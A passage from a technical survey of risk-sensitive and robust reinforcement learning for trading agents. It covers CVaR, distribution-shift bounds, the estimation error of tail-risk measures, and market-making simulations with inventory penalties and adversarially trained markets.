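| 20% at −60, 80% at +2 | −10.4 | None | None | None |

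CVaR gives the same floor for every change within its limit, so its floor is very conservative for the mild change in the first row. The other two floors fall gradually as the change grows. All three fail in the last row, where both divergences are infinite.

### When prices move to new places

Any measure based on reweighting treats all outcomes absent from training alike. If the only price falls in training were exactly 20, a fall of 20.1 counts as no closer to the training data than a fall of 60. The Wasserstein (or transport) distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so it treats 20.1 as very close to 20.

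Schneider and colleagues give the adversary both kinds of budget. It may reweight the price paths in the training data up to a chi-squared divergence of τ, and it may also move the paths themselves up to a transport distance of ε. Their Theorem 3.6 states that for small budgets

worst expected loss ≈ expected loss + Υ·ε + σ·√τ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss across paths, and Υ measures how steeply the loss rises when a path moves in its most harmful direction. Any interaction between the two budgets is too small to appear at this order.

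A policy can have a low σ and a high Υ. Suppose a fund holds 100 units of a pegged currency whose price never moved in training. The variance of its profit is zero, and so is its CVaR at every tail share, because there is only one outcome to reweight. But Υ is 100, so a 0.05 fall in the price costs the fund 5.

For a dealer, Υ is roughly the size of the position, so the inventory penalty is the only one of the three that reduces Υ directly. This is an argument for a fixed φ, because a penalty scaled by the current variance, as Feys recommends, disappears for a pegged currency and leaves the dealer free to build up a large position before the peg breaks.

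The theorem requires small budgets and a loss that changes smoothly as prices move. The loss on a holding of shares is proportional to the price move, so the estimate also works for large moves. An option's sensitivity changes with the price, so the estimate can be badly wrong after a crash. Schneider and colleagues turned the formula into a training method. In their simulated nonstationary market, hedging agents trained against both budgets had lower tail losses than agents trained against either one alone.

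They also used transport to handle gradual change. They assume that no path moves farther than ϱ from one period to the next. Older data can then be off by more, so the safety margin has to grow with the age of the data. By their formula, with distances averaged as root mean squares, an agent that weights the last 100 periods equally needs a margin of about 58ϱ. An agent that uses only the last ten periods needs about 6ϱ, but it has a tenth of the data and must add a larger margin for estimation error. The assumption fits a market in which spreads narrow over several years, but not a peg that breaks overnight, unless ϱ is at least as large as the break.

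When an agent acts over many steps, the adversary usually has a transport budget for each step. In the standard approach, described in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this budget is the radius of a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the next state for every state and action. The adversary can use the full radius at every step, as in Osogami's theorem, so even a radius of 0.01 per minute lets the price drift by 3.9 against the agent over 390 minutes.

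### Protecting CVaR instead of the mean

Ensuring a good CVaR in deployment is harder than ensuring a good mean. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, maximise the lowest CVaR at tail share α over a set of possible environments. In their simplest case, the probability of each transition may grow by a factor of up to K. They conclude that the problem is then equivalent to maximising the CVaR at tail share α/K in the training environment, so existing algorithms would be enough.

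This is the general rule derived above with η = K, and it is correct for a single step. It fails over several steps because Ni and Lai limit how much probabilities can grow at each step, while the CVaR of the total depends on how much the probabilities of whole paths grow. In the ten-trade example with K = 2, if the probability of each loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the environment is still inside their set. Under their rule, the CVaR at 0.1 should be no lower than the training CVaR at 0.05, which is −12.8, but it is actually −27.2. A valid floor has to allow for path probabilities growing by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over ten trades, which means using a tail share of about 0.0001, where the training CVaR is −49.

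Ni and Lai also let the limit vary with the state and the action. This is useful in trading, where a developer may trust a simulator on ordinary afternoons but not in the minutes after a central bank announcement. They define a measure for this case, NCVaR, and compute it by extending Chow and colleagues' value iteration. When every limit is 1, the extension reduces to the original algorithm, so it has the same fault. Varying the limit is a sound idea, but a developer would need to train the agent another way, such as with a policy gradient on episodes from a deliberately altered simulator.

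### Caution that fades as data accumulate

Choosing K or ε requires a guess about how wrong the model is. Bayesian methods try to infer this from the data. They rely on separating uncertainty about the environment, which shrinks with more data, from chance within the environment, which more data cannot reduce. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains this distinction and notes that preparing for the worst model in a set can reduce performance in most cases to guard against a very unlikely one.

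Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a posterior distribution, which gives each possible model a probability given the data. At each step, their agent calculates the expected value of an action under every model and then takes the CVaR of those values across models. This penalizes uncertainty about which model is true, but not the randomness within a model.

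They proved that this makes the agent underestimate the value of its policy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions, so four times as much data halves the underestimate. The deduction at each step is also proportional to a factor that rises from 0.80 at a tail share of 0.5 to 2.06 at a tail share of 0.05.

This makes sense if the environment stays the same, since an agent that knows its environment has less reason to be cautious. If the environment changes, the agent is still most confident about the conditions it has seen most often, even if they no longer apply. After a long calm period, it would enter a crisis with little caution.

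The Bayesian approach has one advantage over reweighting. Wang and Zhou's starting assumptions give some probability to every next state on the developer's list, even if it has never occurred. Suppose the list for a pegged currency contains "peg holds" and "peg breaks", and the peg has held for 1,000 days. The estimated daily probability of a break is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, when averaged over all models, and about 0.4% when averaged over the 5% of models in which a break is most likely. An agent trained on the same 1,000 days with ordinary CVaR would treat the probability as zero. But the developer still has to put the event on the list and decide how much the agent would lose if it happened.

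Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply one risk measure to outcomes and a second one to models. The insurance strategy illustrates how this differs from pooling the models. Suppose two models are equally plausible, one with the training probabilities and one with both losses twice as frequent. Pooling them gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, and a CVaR at 0.1 of −9.5. Taking the CVaR under each model gives −8 and −11, and averaging over the worse half of the models gives −11. The second approach measures what a risk manager would want to know, which is how bad the tail could be if the model is wrong.

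Han and colleagues also put an upper bound on how much an error in the model can distort the agent's estimates. For CVaR applied at every step, the bound is proportional to 1/α, where α is the tail share. At α = 0.05, it is 40 times the bound for the expected value. The actual distortion may be much smaller, but the bound shows that the objective meant to make an agent safer can also be the most sensitive to a wrong model.

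With enough training, their agent converges to a policy close to the best one for the training environment. To keep some robustness, they suggest stopping training early or accepting a less precise solution. This remedy is awkward because the agent's remaining caution then depends on when training stopped, not on how different the deployment environment might be.

### Shifts that were rare in training

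Sometimes the training data contain the dangerous conditions, but only in a few places. In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, Londschien (2026) studied this case for prediction models whose data come from many environments, such as days, regions or hospitals. A large average error in an environment is a sign that the environment has shifted, while a large variance of the errors around that average means that it is noisy.

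Ordinary anchor regression minimises the average variance plus a multiple c of the average squared shift error. A rare shift contributes little to that average, so protecting against it requires a large c. Londschien replaces the average with a CVaR, which in this case covers the highest α share because errors are losses:

average variance + c · CVaR_α(squared average error).

In one example, 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction, and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs c = 10 to cover the rare shifts. At that setting it also protects against shifts of size 3 in the common direction, which never occurred. The CVaR version with α = 0.1 covers the rare shifts at c = 1, so it loses less accuracy on the common data.

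Londschien proved that the objective equals the worst expected squared error over a specific set of shifts. If α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the set contains every shift in training, its mirror image and all mixtures of these, each scaled by √c. With c = 4, the set includes shifts twice as large as any in the data. The guarantee therefore covers new values, which reweighting cannot produce. It can do so because the theorem assumes a linear model, in which the effect of a large shift follows from the effect of a small one.

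Londschien also trained models to predict fares on about six million New York taxi trips from July 2019, and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. At a similar average error, the CVaR version of anchor regression had smaller errors than the ordinary version in the worst tenth of pickup zones. This held for a linear model, a tree-based model and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model.

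For trading, the method's main drawback is its treatment of noise. The guarantee assumes that each shift comes with the average noise of the training data, because Londschien did not want noisy environments to dominate the result. In a market, the rare and dangerous weeks are often those when prices swing widely in both directions without a clear trend. The average error in such weeks can be close to zero, in which case the method would give them no extra weight. Applying CVaR to each week's total error would give these weeks more weight. Londschien considers this a fault in prediction, but a trader might well want it. The theorem also covers only models that predict, not agents whose own trades move the price.

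## Statistical studies: learning the tail from few losses

The theorems above assume the training probabilities are known. In practice an agent has only a sample of episodes, and CVaR at tail share α uses only the worst fraction α of them, so the agent can misjudge its risk even if the market never changes.

Suppose a developer runs the insurance strategy, whose outcomes are +2, −5 and −20, for 100 episodes and estimates its CVaR at tail share 0.1. The true value is −8. The probability that no episode ends at −20 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. When that happens, the worst ten episodes are typically eight −5s and two +2s, which gives an estimate of −3.6. The table assumes eight −5s in every sample.

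| Number of −20s in the sample | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | −3.6 |
| 1 | 27% | −5.8 |
| 2 | 27% | −8.0 |
| 3 | 18% | −9.5 |
| 4 or more | 14% | −11 or lower |

The strategy looks safer than it is in two samples out of five. Choosing between strategies makes this worse. If an agent compares twenty such strategies with independent losses, there is a 94% chance that at least one shows no loss of 20, and the agent will prefer it.

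El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2018), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, give the approximate standard error of a CVaR estimated from n episodes:

SD((VaR − R)⁺) / (α√n).

The insurance strategy has a VaR of −5 at tail share 0.05, and with probability 0.02 its return falls 15 below that. Its true CVaR is −11, and an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 4.2. The standard error of the mean is 0.36, about a twelfth as large, so the developer would need about 14,000 episodes to estimate the CVaR as precisely as the mean from 100. If returns follow a normal distribution, the CVaR's standard error is only 2.5 times that of the mean.

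A simulator can produce 14,000 episodes, but someone has to calibrate it to real price data, which is scarce. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 5% contains only about 12.5 days.

### Samples with no safest portfolio

In *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005) minimised expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, on simulated returns and found that some samples had no best portfolio, because the estimated risk kept falling as the positions grew. In *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008) traced this to assets that happen to beat others throughout a sample, and showed that every coherent measure has the same problem.

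Suppose asset A returned 3% and then 1% over two months, while asset B returned 2% and then −1%. A fund could have borrowed and sold B worth ten times its capital, then put the proceeds and its capital into A. It would have gained 13% in the first month and 21% in the second. Larger positions would have gained more in both months, so nothing in this sample limits the position size.

The proof uses the four conditions for coherence. Buying A and selling the same amount of B gained at least 1 in each month, so by monotonicity and translation invariance its risk is at most −1. The risk of a hundred such positions is then at most −100, by positive homogeneity. By subadditivity, adding them to any portfolio lowers its risk by at least 100, so no portfolio has the lowest risk. Variance doesn't have this problem because it is never negative.

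Such accidents become more likely as the number of assets grows. Kondor and colleagues calculated how often a minimum exists in the extreme case where only the worst observation counts. For N assets and T observations of normally distributed returns, the probability is the same as that of getting at least N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With ten assets, a minimum exists 68% of the time for twenty months of data and 99% of the time for thirty months.

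For large portfolios, at the tail shares that banks use, a minimum almost always exists if the ratio of assets to observations is below about 1/2, and almost never if it is above. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, conclude that an investor needs at least twice as many observations as assets for an optimum to exist, and far more for a good one.

For variance the critical ratio is 1. Below that, the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance has a true standard deviation that exceeds the best possible by a factor of about

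1/√(1 − N/T).

With 100 assets and 500 days, the excess is 12%. With 200 days it is 41%, which is poor, but the expected shortfall optimization is then close to having no solution.

A larger tail share α uses more of the data but lowers the critical ratio. A position looks riskless once the worst fraction α of its outcomes averages more than zero, which happens more easily as α grows. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, so any difference between two sample averages justifies an unlimited bet.

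Fitting a normal distribution to the data and computing expected shortfall from the fit reduces the problem but does not remove it. At tail share 0.05, the estimated risk is 2.06 standard deviations minus the mean, so a position still looks riskless if its sample mean is more than 2.06 times its sample standard deviation. For large portfolios, the critical ratio is about 0.81.

Real traders face position limits, which stop positions from growing without bound. But the optimiser then goes to the limit in whichever asset did best in the sample, and may jump to a different limit in the next sample. A trading agent capped at 50 shares could likewise hold all 50 because of a pattern that existed only in its training data. Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, calls such patterns a mirage and cites the US housing bubble as a large-scale example, but gives no data to support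 the comparison.

### Fragility with well-behaved data

Even when a minimum exists, it can be a poor guide. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, tested this under conditions that should have been easy. They simulated independent monthly returns on five stock indices from a normal distribution, under which minimising variance and minimising CVaR should give the same portfolio. They also gave each simulated investor the true expected returns, so only the risk had to be estimated from the data.

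Each investor chose a portfolio with an expected return of 0.4% a month. Lim and colleagues repeated the exercise 50 times and calculated the true average loss in the worst 1% of months. They also tried two markets in which all five indices have a 5% chance each month of crashing together. The size of the crash follows an exponential distribution in one market and a heavier-tailed power law in the other.

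| Market and sample | True tail loss, variance minimised | True tail loss, CVaR minimised | Tail loss the CVaR investor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 50 months | 6.1–6.9% | 6.2–9.4% | 1.7–5.9% |
| Normal, 400 months | 6.1–6.2% | 6.1–7.1% | 4.8–6.9% |
| Exponential crashes, 50 months | 27–30% | 27–106% | 11–50% |
| Power-law crashes, 50 months | 11–12% | 11–18% | 5–9% |

In the normal market, the variance investor got about as reliable a portfolio from four years of data as the CVaR investor got from 33. With 50 months of data, every CVaR investor also underestimated the risk, since even the highest expected loss was below the lowest true loss. The optimiser selects portfolios with a small estimated tail loss, so it tends to select those whose estimate is too low.

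A tail share of 0.01 is a severe test with only 50 months of data, because the worst 1% is half a month and the estimate depends entirely on the single worst month. But El Karoui and colleagues found similar results with a tail share of 0.05 and 250 days of normally distributed returns on ten stocks. Among portfolios with the same expected return of 0.1% a day, the true tail loss ranged from 1.3% to 4%.

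CVaR did better than variance in one of the comparisons, where investors in the power-law market ignored expected returns and only minimised risk. With 400 months of data, true tail losses were 10–12% with CVaR and 10–16% with variance. With 50 months, variance was still safer. CVaR has an advantage when crashes are large and the record contains enough of them.

The inventory penalty avoids most of this difficulty. A dealer always knows its own position. At most, it needs to estimate the variance of the price, and it can use every observation to do so.

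### Penalising unreliable estimates

Statisticians often handle noisy estimates with regularisation, which restricts the solution so that it follows the sample less closely. El Karoui and colleagues limit the estimated variance of the estimates of the portfolio's mean and CVaR. This can stop the optimiser from choosing a portfolio that looks safe only because of one or two lucky observations. The limits introduce a bias that remains however much data arrive, but with a few hundred observations the gain in stability can outweigh it.

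They also offer a simpler alternative for returns that follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal and the heavier-tailed t distributions. CVaR is then a fixed combination of the mean and the standard deviation, so an investor who wants a low CVaR at a given expected return can minimise variance, which is easier to estimate.

In simulations with normal and other elliptical returns, minimising variance gave the best portfolios, followed by the penalised CVaR method and then plain CVaR. When rare crashes hit all the stocks at once, the penalised method was best on average, and minimising variance was no better than plain CVaR. The best method therefore depends on the shape of the tail, which is the hardest part to estimate from a small sample. The strength of the penalty also has to suit the market. El Karoui and colleagues used a mild penalty for elliptical returns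 and a much stronger one for crashes, and suggest that investors choose the strength by testing on data not used for fitting.

*Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization* (Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda, 2013) instead uses robust optimisation, which optimises the portfolio for the worst estimation error within a stated set.

### How slowly heavy tails reveal themselves

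Most early error bounds for CVaR assumed that losses are bounded or that very large ones are extremely rare. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of loss^(1+λ) is at most some number M, for a λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ allows heavier tails, and with λ = 1 the variance is finite. A learner that picks the decision with the best CVaR in n independent observations then falls short of the truly best decision by at most about

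(C/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (d·log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where d measures how flexible the set of possible decisions is and C depends only on λ and the confidence required. They also proved a lower bound with the same dependence on α and the same exponent, so no other method can achieve a better rate without stronger assumptions.

Halving the error takes four times as much data when λ = 1, eight times when λ = 0.5 and 32 times when λ = 0.25, ignoring the logarithm. Some observations, such as trading days, depend on one another. If that dependence fades quickly, the effective sample shrinks by a further factor of log n.

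At a tail share α of 0.05, the factor 1/α makes the bound 20 times as large as the bound for the mean. This is a worst case, and the corresponding ratio of standard errors was smaller, at 12 for the insurance strategy and 2.5 for normal returns.

The same exponent appears in a bound on how far CVaR can move under distribution shift. If training and deployment differ in a fraction ε of their probability, the CVaR of any fixed decision changes by at most a constant times ε^(λ/(1+λ))/α. Unlike the reweighting bounds, this one covers new outcomes. But it requires M to hold in deployment too, so the developer needs to know in advance roughly how bad the new outcomes could be.

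### One observation can change the decision

Estimation errors matter most when they change what the agent does. Suppose an agent has 100 episodes of the insurance strategy, including two −20s and eight −5s, and an alternative whose CVaR it knows to be −7. The estimate for the insurance strategy is −8, so the agent correctly picks the alternative. Deleting one of the −20 episodes raises the estimate to −5.9, and the agent switches to the insurance strategy.

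With bounded losses like these, such reversals become exponentially rare as the sample grows. Mulumudi and colleagues proved that they can become rare far more slowly when losses have heavy tails. In their example, one of two decisions is strictly better, but the probability that changing a single one of the n observations would reverse the choice is at least of order n^(−λ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces this lower bound only about tenfold.

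They contrast this with learning from averages, but heavy tails affect averages too, since a loss of size n shifts the average of n observations by 1. CVaR is more sensitive to such losses because it can give the same loss up to 1/α times as much weight.

The cutoff between the tail and the rest, the VaR, is another source of instability. When few outcomes lie near it, a tiny change in the data can move it a long way. At tail share 0.1, the estimated VaR of a batch of 100 insurance episodes is +2 if nine are losses and −5 if ten are. The CVaR hardly differs between the two batches, but the policy gradient does, because it weights each bad episode by its distance from the VaR. Each −5 episode has a weight of −7 in the first batch and zero in the second.

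### What truncation and medians can repair

Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator for data that contain errors as well as heavy tails, called truncated median-of-means. For a given threshold y, it works as follows:

1. Split the episodes into blocks.
2. Cap each episode's shortfall below y at a fixed maximum, and average the capped shortfalls within each block.
3. Take the median of the block averages and put it into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula in place of the ordinary average.

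The learner then searches for the best combination of decision and threshold. A wrongly recorded price can spoil the average of its block, but it doesn't spoil the median as long as most blocks are sound. If a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, the error bound gains a term proportional to ε^(λ/(1+λ))/α. More data cannot reduce this term, and Mulumudi and colleagues regard it as unavoidable.

The median can exclude a genuine crash just as it excludes a recording error. If the 100 insurance episodes are split into ten blocks with one of the ten losses in each, eight blocks contain a −5 and two contain a −20. The median estimate of CVaR is then −5 instead of −8, because it leaves out the large losses that CVaR is supposed to measure. With 1,000 episodes in ten blocks, a typical block contains two −20s and the estimate is close to −8. The remedy works only when the data already contain many large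 losses, and it cannot account for a loss that never occurred.

The method is also impractical for a neural network because it compares candidate decisions across a fine grid, which is feasible only when a decision has a few adjustable numbers. Capping the losses without the blocks and the median works with ordinary gradient training and achieves the best possible rate when the data contain no errors. The suggested cap is (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), which rises with the sample size n. For the insurance strategy with λ = 1, M is 10 if gains count as zero, so the cap for 100 episodes is about 32 and leaves the −20s unchanged. In a real market, the developer would have to guess both M and λ.

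### Estimating the whole distribution first

Another way to use more of the data is to estimate the full distribution of outcomes for each action and calculate CVaR from it. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, compared this with training directly on CVaR. They studied medical treatment rules, which choose between two treatments based on a patient's characteristics.

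They simulated 200 training patients with 20 characteristics each and tested the rules after one of two changes. In one test, many training patients had extreme characteristics but few new patients did. In the other, treatment outcomes were noisier in training than in deployment. The distribution-first rule used a kernel method, which predicts a patient's outcomes from those of similar patients. The table gives the CVaR of the outcomes at tail share 0.25, averaged over 100 repetitions. Higher values are better.

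| Rule | Patients change | Outcome noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | −0.142 | −0.016 |
| Direct training, tail share 0.1 | −0.656 | −0.594 |
| Direct training, tail share 0.25 | −0.573 | −0.550 |
| Direct training, tail share 0.5 | −0.528 | −0.497 |
| Whole distribution first | −0.323 | −0.114 |

Estimating the distribution first left a smaller gap to the best possible rule than direct training at the same tail share, by 58% when the patients changed and by 82% when the noise changed. The directly trained rules also improved as their tail share grew, even though the test always used a share of 0.25, so a rule trained on half of the outcomes can protect the worst quarter better than one trained only on that quarter.

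The tests favoured this result in some ways. One treatment only shifted the outcome up or down relative to the other, so the same rule was best for the mean and for every tail share, and learning from ordinary outcomes had no disadvantage. Both changes also made conditions calmer, but a change to more volatile conditions is the greater danger for a trading agent. In the noise test, the extreme training outcomes were unusually good, so the test does not show how either method copes when losses are missing from the training data.

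Without a shift, the ranking could reverse. In a separate simulation with normal noise, 1,000 patients and ten characteristics, direct training at tail share 0.25 scored −0.060 and the kernel method scored −0.144, where the best possible score was −0.015. A random-forest version of the distribution-first approach scored −0.062. Fang and colleagues recommend the forest as the default because the kernel method deteriorates quickly as the number of characteristics grows, but they did not report how the forest performs under the two shifts.

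They also compared the methods on data from an HIV trial, randomly splitting 1,046 participants into training and test groups. The forest rule for CVaR at tail share 0.25 scored −105.4 and the directly trained rule −108.0, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 20 across the splits. The forest rule had a lower average outcome, 45.0 against 52.9.

Distributional reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to agents by learning from every episode. A treatment rule makes one decision per patient, so choosing the treatment with the best CVaR is correct once the distributions are accurate. But an agent that trades all day makes many decisions, and if it maximises CVaR separately at each step, it can choose badly even when it estimates every distribution perfectly.

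## Simulation experiments: market-making agents in changed markets

Researchers have trained many simulated dealers with inventory penalties, and these penalties usually make profits steadier in the training market. Evidence about changed markets is much scarcer, because most studies train a new agent for each market.

### Dampening the profit on inventory

In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018) used records from January to August 2010 to rebuild the order books of ten European stocks, which list outstanding bids and asks on an exchange. Their agents trained on about 120 days and then traded on 40 later days, so the test covered changes in the market between the two periods, but only within one year and for the same stocks. Because the prices were recorded, the agents' own orders could not move them.

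The plain reward was the agent's profit, including gains and losses on its inventory. Symmetric dampening removed 60% of every inventory gain and loss. Asymmetric dampening removed 60% of the gains only, so a gain of 10 counted as 4 and a loss of 10 still counted as 10. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of daily profit on the test days for five of the stocks, in units of 10,000 times each stock's average spread.

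| Stock | Plain profit | Symmetric dampening | Asymmetric dampening |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.5 ± 155.3 | −11.8 ± 214.2 | 13.9 ± 10.6 |
| Vodafone | 6.7 ± 37.3 | 8.9 ± 93.1 | 9.6 ± 6.9 |
| GSK | 13.5 ± 29.9 | 30.0 ± 135.9 | 9.6 ± 10.7 |
| Santander | 39.6 ± 255.7 | 27.4 ± 155.9 | 5.8 ± 13.2 |
| ING | −11.0 ± 343.3 | 90.1 ± 446.1 | −6.7 ± 68.8 |

Asymmetric dampening lowered the standard deviation on all ten stocks, by 64% to 97%. It raised the mean on five and lowered it on the other five. Symmetric dampening raised the standard deviation on nine of the ten.

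A likely reason is that symmetric dampening does not penalise inventory when the price follows a random walk, because the average inventory profit is then zero and scaling it to 40% leaves it at zero. Asymmetric dampening works like a penalty on inventory losses, so it discourages holding any position, especially in volatile markets.

The study's final agent combined asymmetric dampening with market information, including volatility. It usually held very little stock, but its profits were not always steady. On ING it held 10 shares on average, compared with 2,508 for a simple rule that always quoted at the same multiple of the spread. Yet the agent's profit had a higher standard deviation than the rule's (29 against 23), and the agent lost money on average. One possible explanation is the cost of clearing inventory with market orders, which pay the spread instead of earning it.

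### Competing dealers

Historical records cannot show how rival dealers would have responded, so Ganesh and colleagues simulated a market with 20 investors, each of whom buys or sells one unit at every step, trading with whichever dealer offers the better price. They tested penalties on the standard deviation of inventory profit, on its variance and on inventory losses. All three made inventory and inventory profit less variable and brought the average position closer to zero. However, they tested only one coefficient for each penalty, small enough that the agent kept trading, so the results do not show which penalty is best.

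Caution also reduces profit more when rivals are less cautious. In a separate test, an agent without a penalty competed against a rule-based dealer that weighed profit against risk and aimed for half of the market. The dealer earned 4.4 more per step than the agent, in the study's units, when it ignored risk, but 26.4 less when its risk coefficient was 2. A coefficient that suits one set of rivals may therefore reduce profit too much against another.

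The agents without a penalty also learned to bet on price trends. In a steadily falling market, the agent held an average of −16 units, meaning it had sold 16 units it did not own. Ganesh and colleagues trained a new agent for each trend and did not test a trend reversal, which would cause such a position to start losing money.

They also simulated investors who knew the next price move in advance. When hedging was free, the agent learned to hedge much more than the rule-based dealer, which had no way to detect them. But the agent had trained with those investors, so this test does not show how an agent would perform if such investors arrived only after training.

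### A fixed penalty in three markets

Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated order books in three markets with different mixes of traders. The first market has only noise traders, who place and cancel orders at random. The second adds tactical traders, who respond to momentary imbalances between bids and asks and cause sudden price jumps. The third also adds strategic traders, who follow a smoothed measure of the imbalance and cause longer price moves.

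The agent acts every 30 seconds for ten minutes and must then close its position. It can place up to 2 or 20 lots at a time, where a lot is the smallest quantity that can trade. The penalty at each step is 0.01 per lot held, long or short. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of cash flow, divided by the maximum number of lots and excluding the penalty.

| Market | Maximum lots | Without penalty | With penalty | Reduction in standard deviation |
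|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | 2 | 7.95 ± 8.20 | 6.03 ± 2.81 | 66% |
| Noise traders | 20 | 5.35 ± 2.39 | 4.66 ± 1.41 | 41% |
| With tactical traders | 2 | 9.55 ± 3.05 | 9.11 ± 2.20 | 28% |
| With tactical traders | 20 | 5.72 ± 1.28 | 5.68 ± 1.03 | 20% |
| With tactical and strategic traders | 2 | 9.05 ± 3.55 | 8.55 ± 2.40 | 32% |
| With tactical and strategic traders | 20 | 5.16 ± 1.35 | 4.99 ± 1.07 | 21% |

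Cheridito and Weiss conclude that a fixed penalty does not control inventory effectively when order flow depends on the state of the market, and they suggest a penalty that varies with that state. Their results could also mean that there was less risk to remove in the two more complex markets. With a maximum of two lots, the standard deviation without a penalty was 3.05 and 3.55 in those markets, compared with 8.20 in the first. With the penalty, profits were steadier in both than in the first market, and the penalty reduced the mean by 5% or 6%, compared with 24% in the first.

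The learning agent trained separately in each market, so these figures do not show how it would perform after a change. The simple rules used for comparison do give some evidence, because they stayed the same in all three markets. One rule controls inventory by offering more lots for sale and bidding for fewer when it holds stock. Another ignores inventory and always quotes equal amounts at the best prices. With 20 lots, their results were:

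| Market | Rule that controls inventory | Rule that ignores inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | 4.26 ± 1.59 | 3.84 ± 2.62 |
| With tactical traders | 1.22 ± 1.92 | 2.88 ± 2.21 |
| With tactical and strategic traders | −1.44 ± 2.12 | 0.73 ± 2.73 |

Inventory control kept the standard deviation lower in every market, but it went from raising average profit to reducing it. Cheridito and Weiss think the rule rebalanced the position just as prices were moving against it. A risk manager who watched only the variance would have noticed little, since the standard deviation rose by about a third while average profit became a loss.

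### Penalties that adapt to the dealer's cash

Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, made the penalty depend on how much cash the dealer has. The reasoning is that a dealer with plenty of cash can afford to hold more stock. The reward sets an inventory threshold, equal to half of the dealer's cash divided by the recent average price. At each step, the penalty is

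c · |profit| · min(1, average inventory / average threshold),

where c is the risk coefficient and the profit is that of the step before the penalty. With c = 0.2 and inventory at half the threshold, the penalty removes 10% of a gain and makes a loss count for 10% more. At the threshold or beyond it, the figure is 20%.

Fernández Vicente compared this reward with three others in ABIDES, a simulator in which many types of trader interact on an exchange. The agents traded in new sessions of the same simulated market they had trained in. Account values are in thousands of dollars and start at 10,000.

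| Reward | Average account value | Average inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Trading profit only, ignoring inventory | 8,338 | 16,569 |
| Fixed charge on absolute inventory | 10,107 | −32 |
| Asymmetric dampening of 10% | 11,672 | 2,975 |
| Adaptive penalty, c = 0.2 | 12,833 | −183 |
| Adaptive penalty, c = 0.5 | 11,688 | 199 |
| Adaptive penalty, c = 1 | 10,176 | −8 |

The adaptive penalty with c = 0.2 looks much better than the fixed one, but the comparison was too uneven to establish that adapting to cash was the reason. Fernández Vicente tried ten coefficients for the adaptive penalty but reports only one for each alternative. The reward with the fixed charge also left out all gains and losses on inventory. The 10% dampening was weak too, since agents in the HSBC tests by Spooner and colleagues only began to abandon large positions at about that level.

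Large coefficients also make the reward for some gains negative, as the squared-profit penalty does. With c = 5, a gain of 10 at the threshold has a penalty of 50, so the agent receives a reward of −40. The agents with coefficients of 5, 10 and 100 all finished within 1% of their starting value.

The threshold rises and falls with the dealer's cash, but the coefficient does not depend on volatility. The penalty still grows somewhat in a volatile market because gains and losses are larger. The main improvement Fernández Vicente proposes is to include volatility in the coefficient.

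### Training against an adversary

A developer can also make a dealer cautious by changing its training market instead of its reward. Spooner and Savani did this in the Avellaneda–Stoikov market, using three versions of it:

- In the fixed market, the price has no trend and customers' orders follow the same probabilities throughout.
- In the random market, each episode has a new trend between −5 and 5 per unit of time. The two numbers that govern customers' orders, A and k, also vary by up to 25% in either direction.
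- In the adversarial market, a second learning agent chooses the trend, A and k at every step, within the same ranges. It can see the dealer's inventory, and its reward is the dealer's loss.

When the adversary controlled only the trend, it learned to push the price down as fast as possible whenever the dealer held stock, and up whenever the dealer was short. A dealer with a position of q shares then loses an average of 5|q| per unit of time. Training against this adversary therefore works like a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the inventory, even if the reward contains only profit. In a market of 200 steps, the penalty is 0.025 per share per step. A quadratic penalty of 0.01q² per step is smaller than this for positions below 2.5 shares and larger above that.

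Spooner and Savani then tested all the dealers in the fixed market, over 100,000 episodes each.

| Training market | Penalty per step | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 67.0 | 12.0 | 1.42 |
| Fixed | 0.001q² | 66.1 | 7.4 | 1.44 |
| Fixed | 0.01q² | 63.4 | 6.8 | 1.60 |
| Random | None | 66.7 | 11.8 | 1.36 |
| Random | 0.001q² | 65.9 | 7.2 | 1.44 |
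| Adversarial | None | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.44 |
| Adversarial | 0.001q² | 64.3 | 6.5 | 1.44 |
| Adversarial | 0.01q² | 62.9 | 6.7 | 1.65 |

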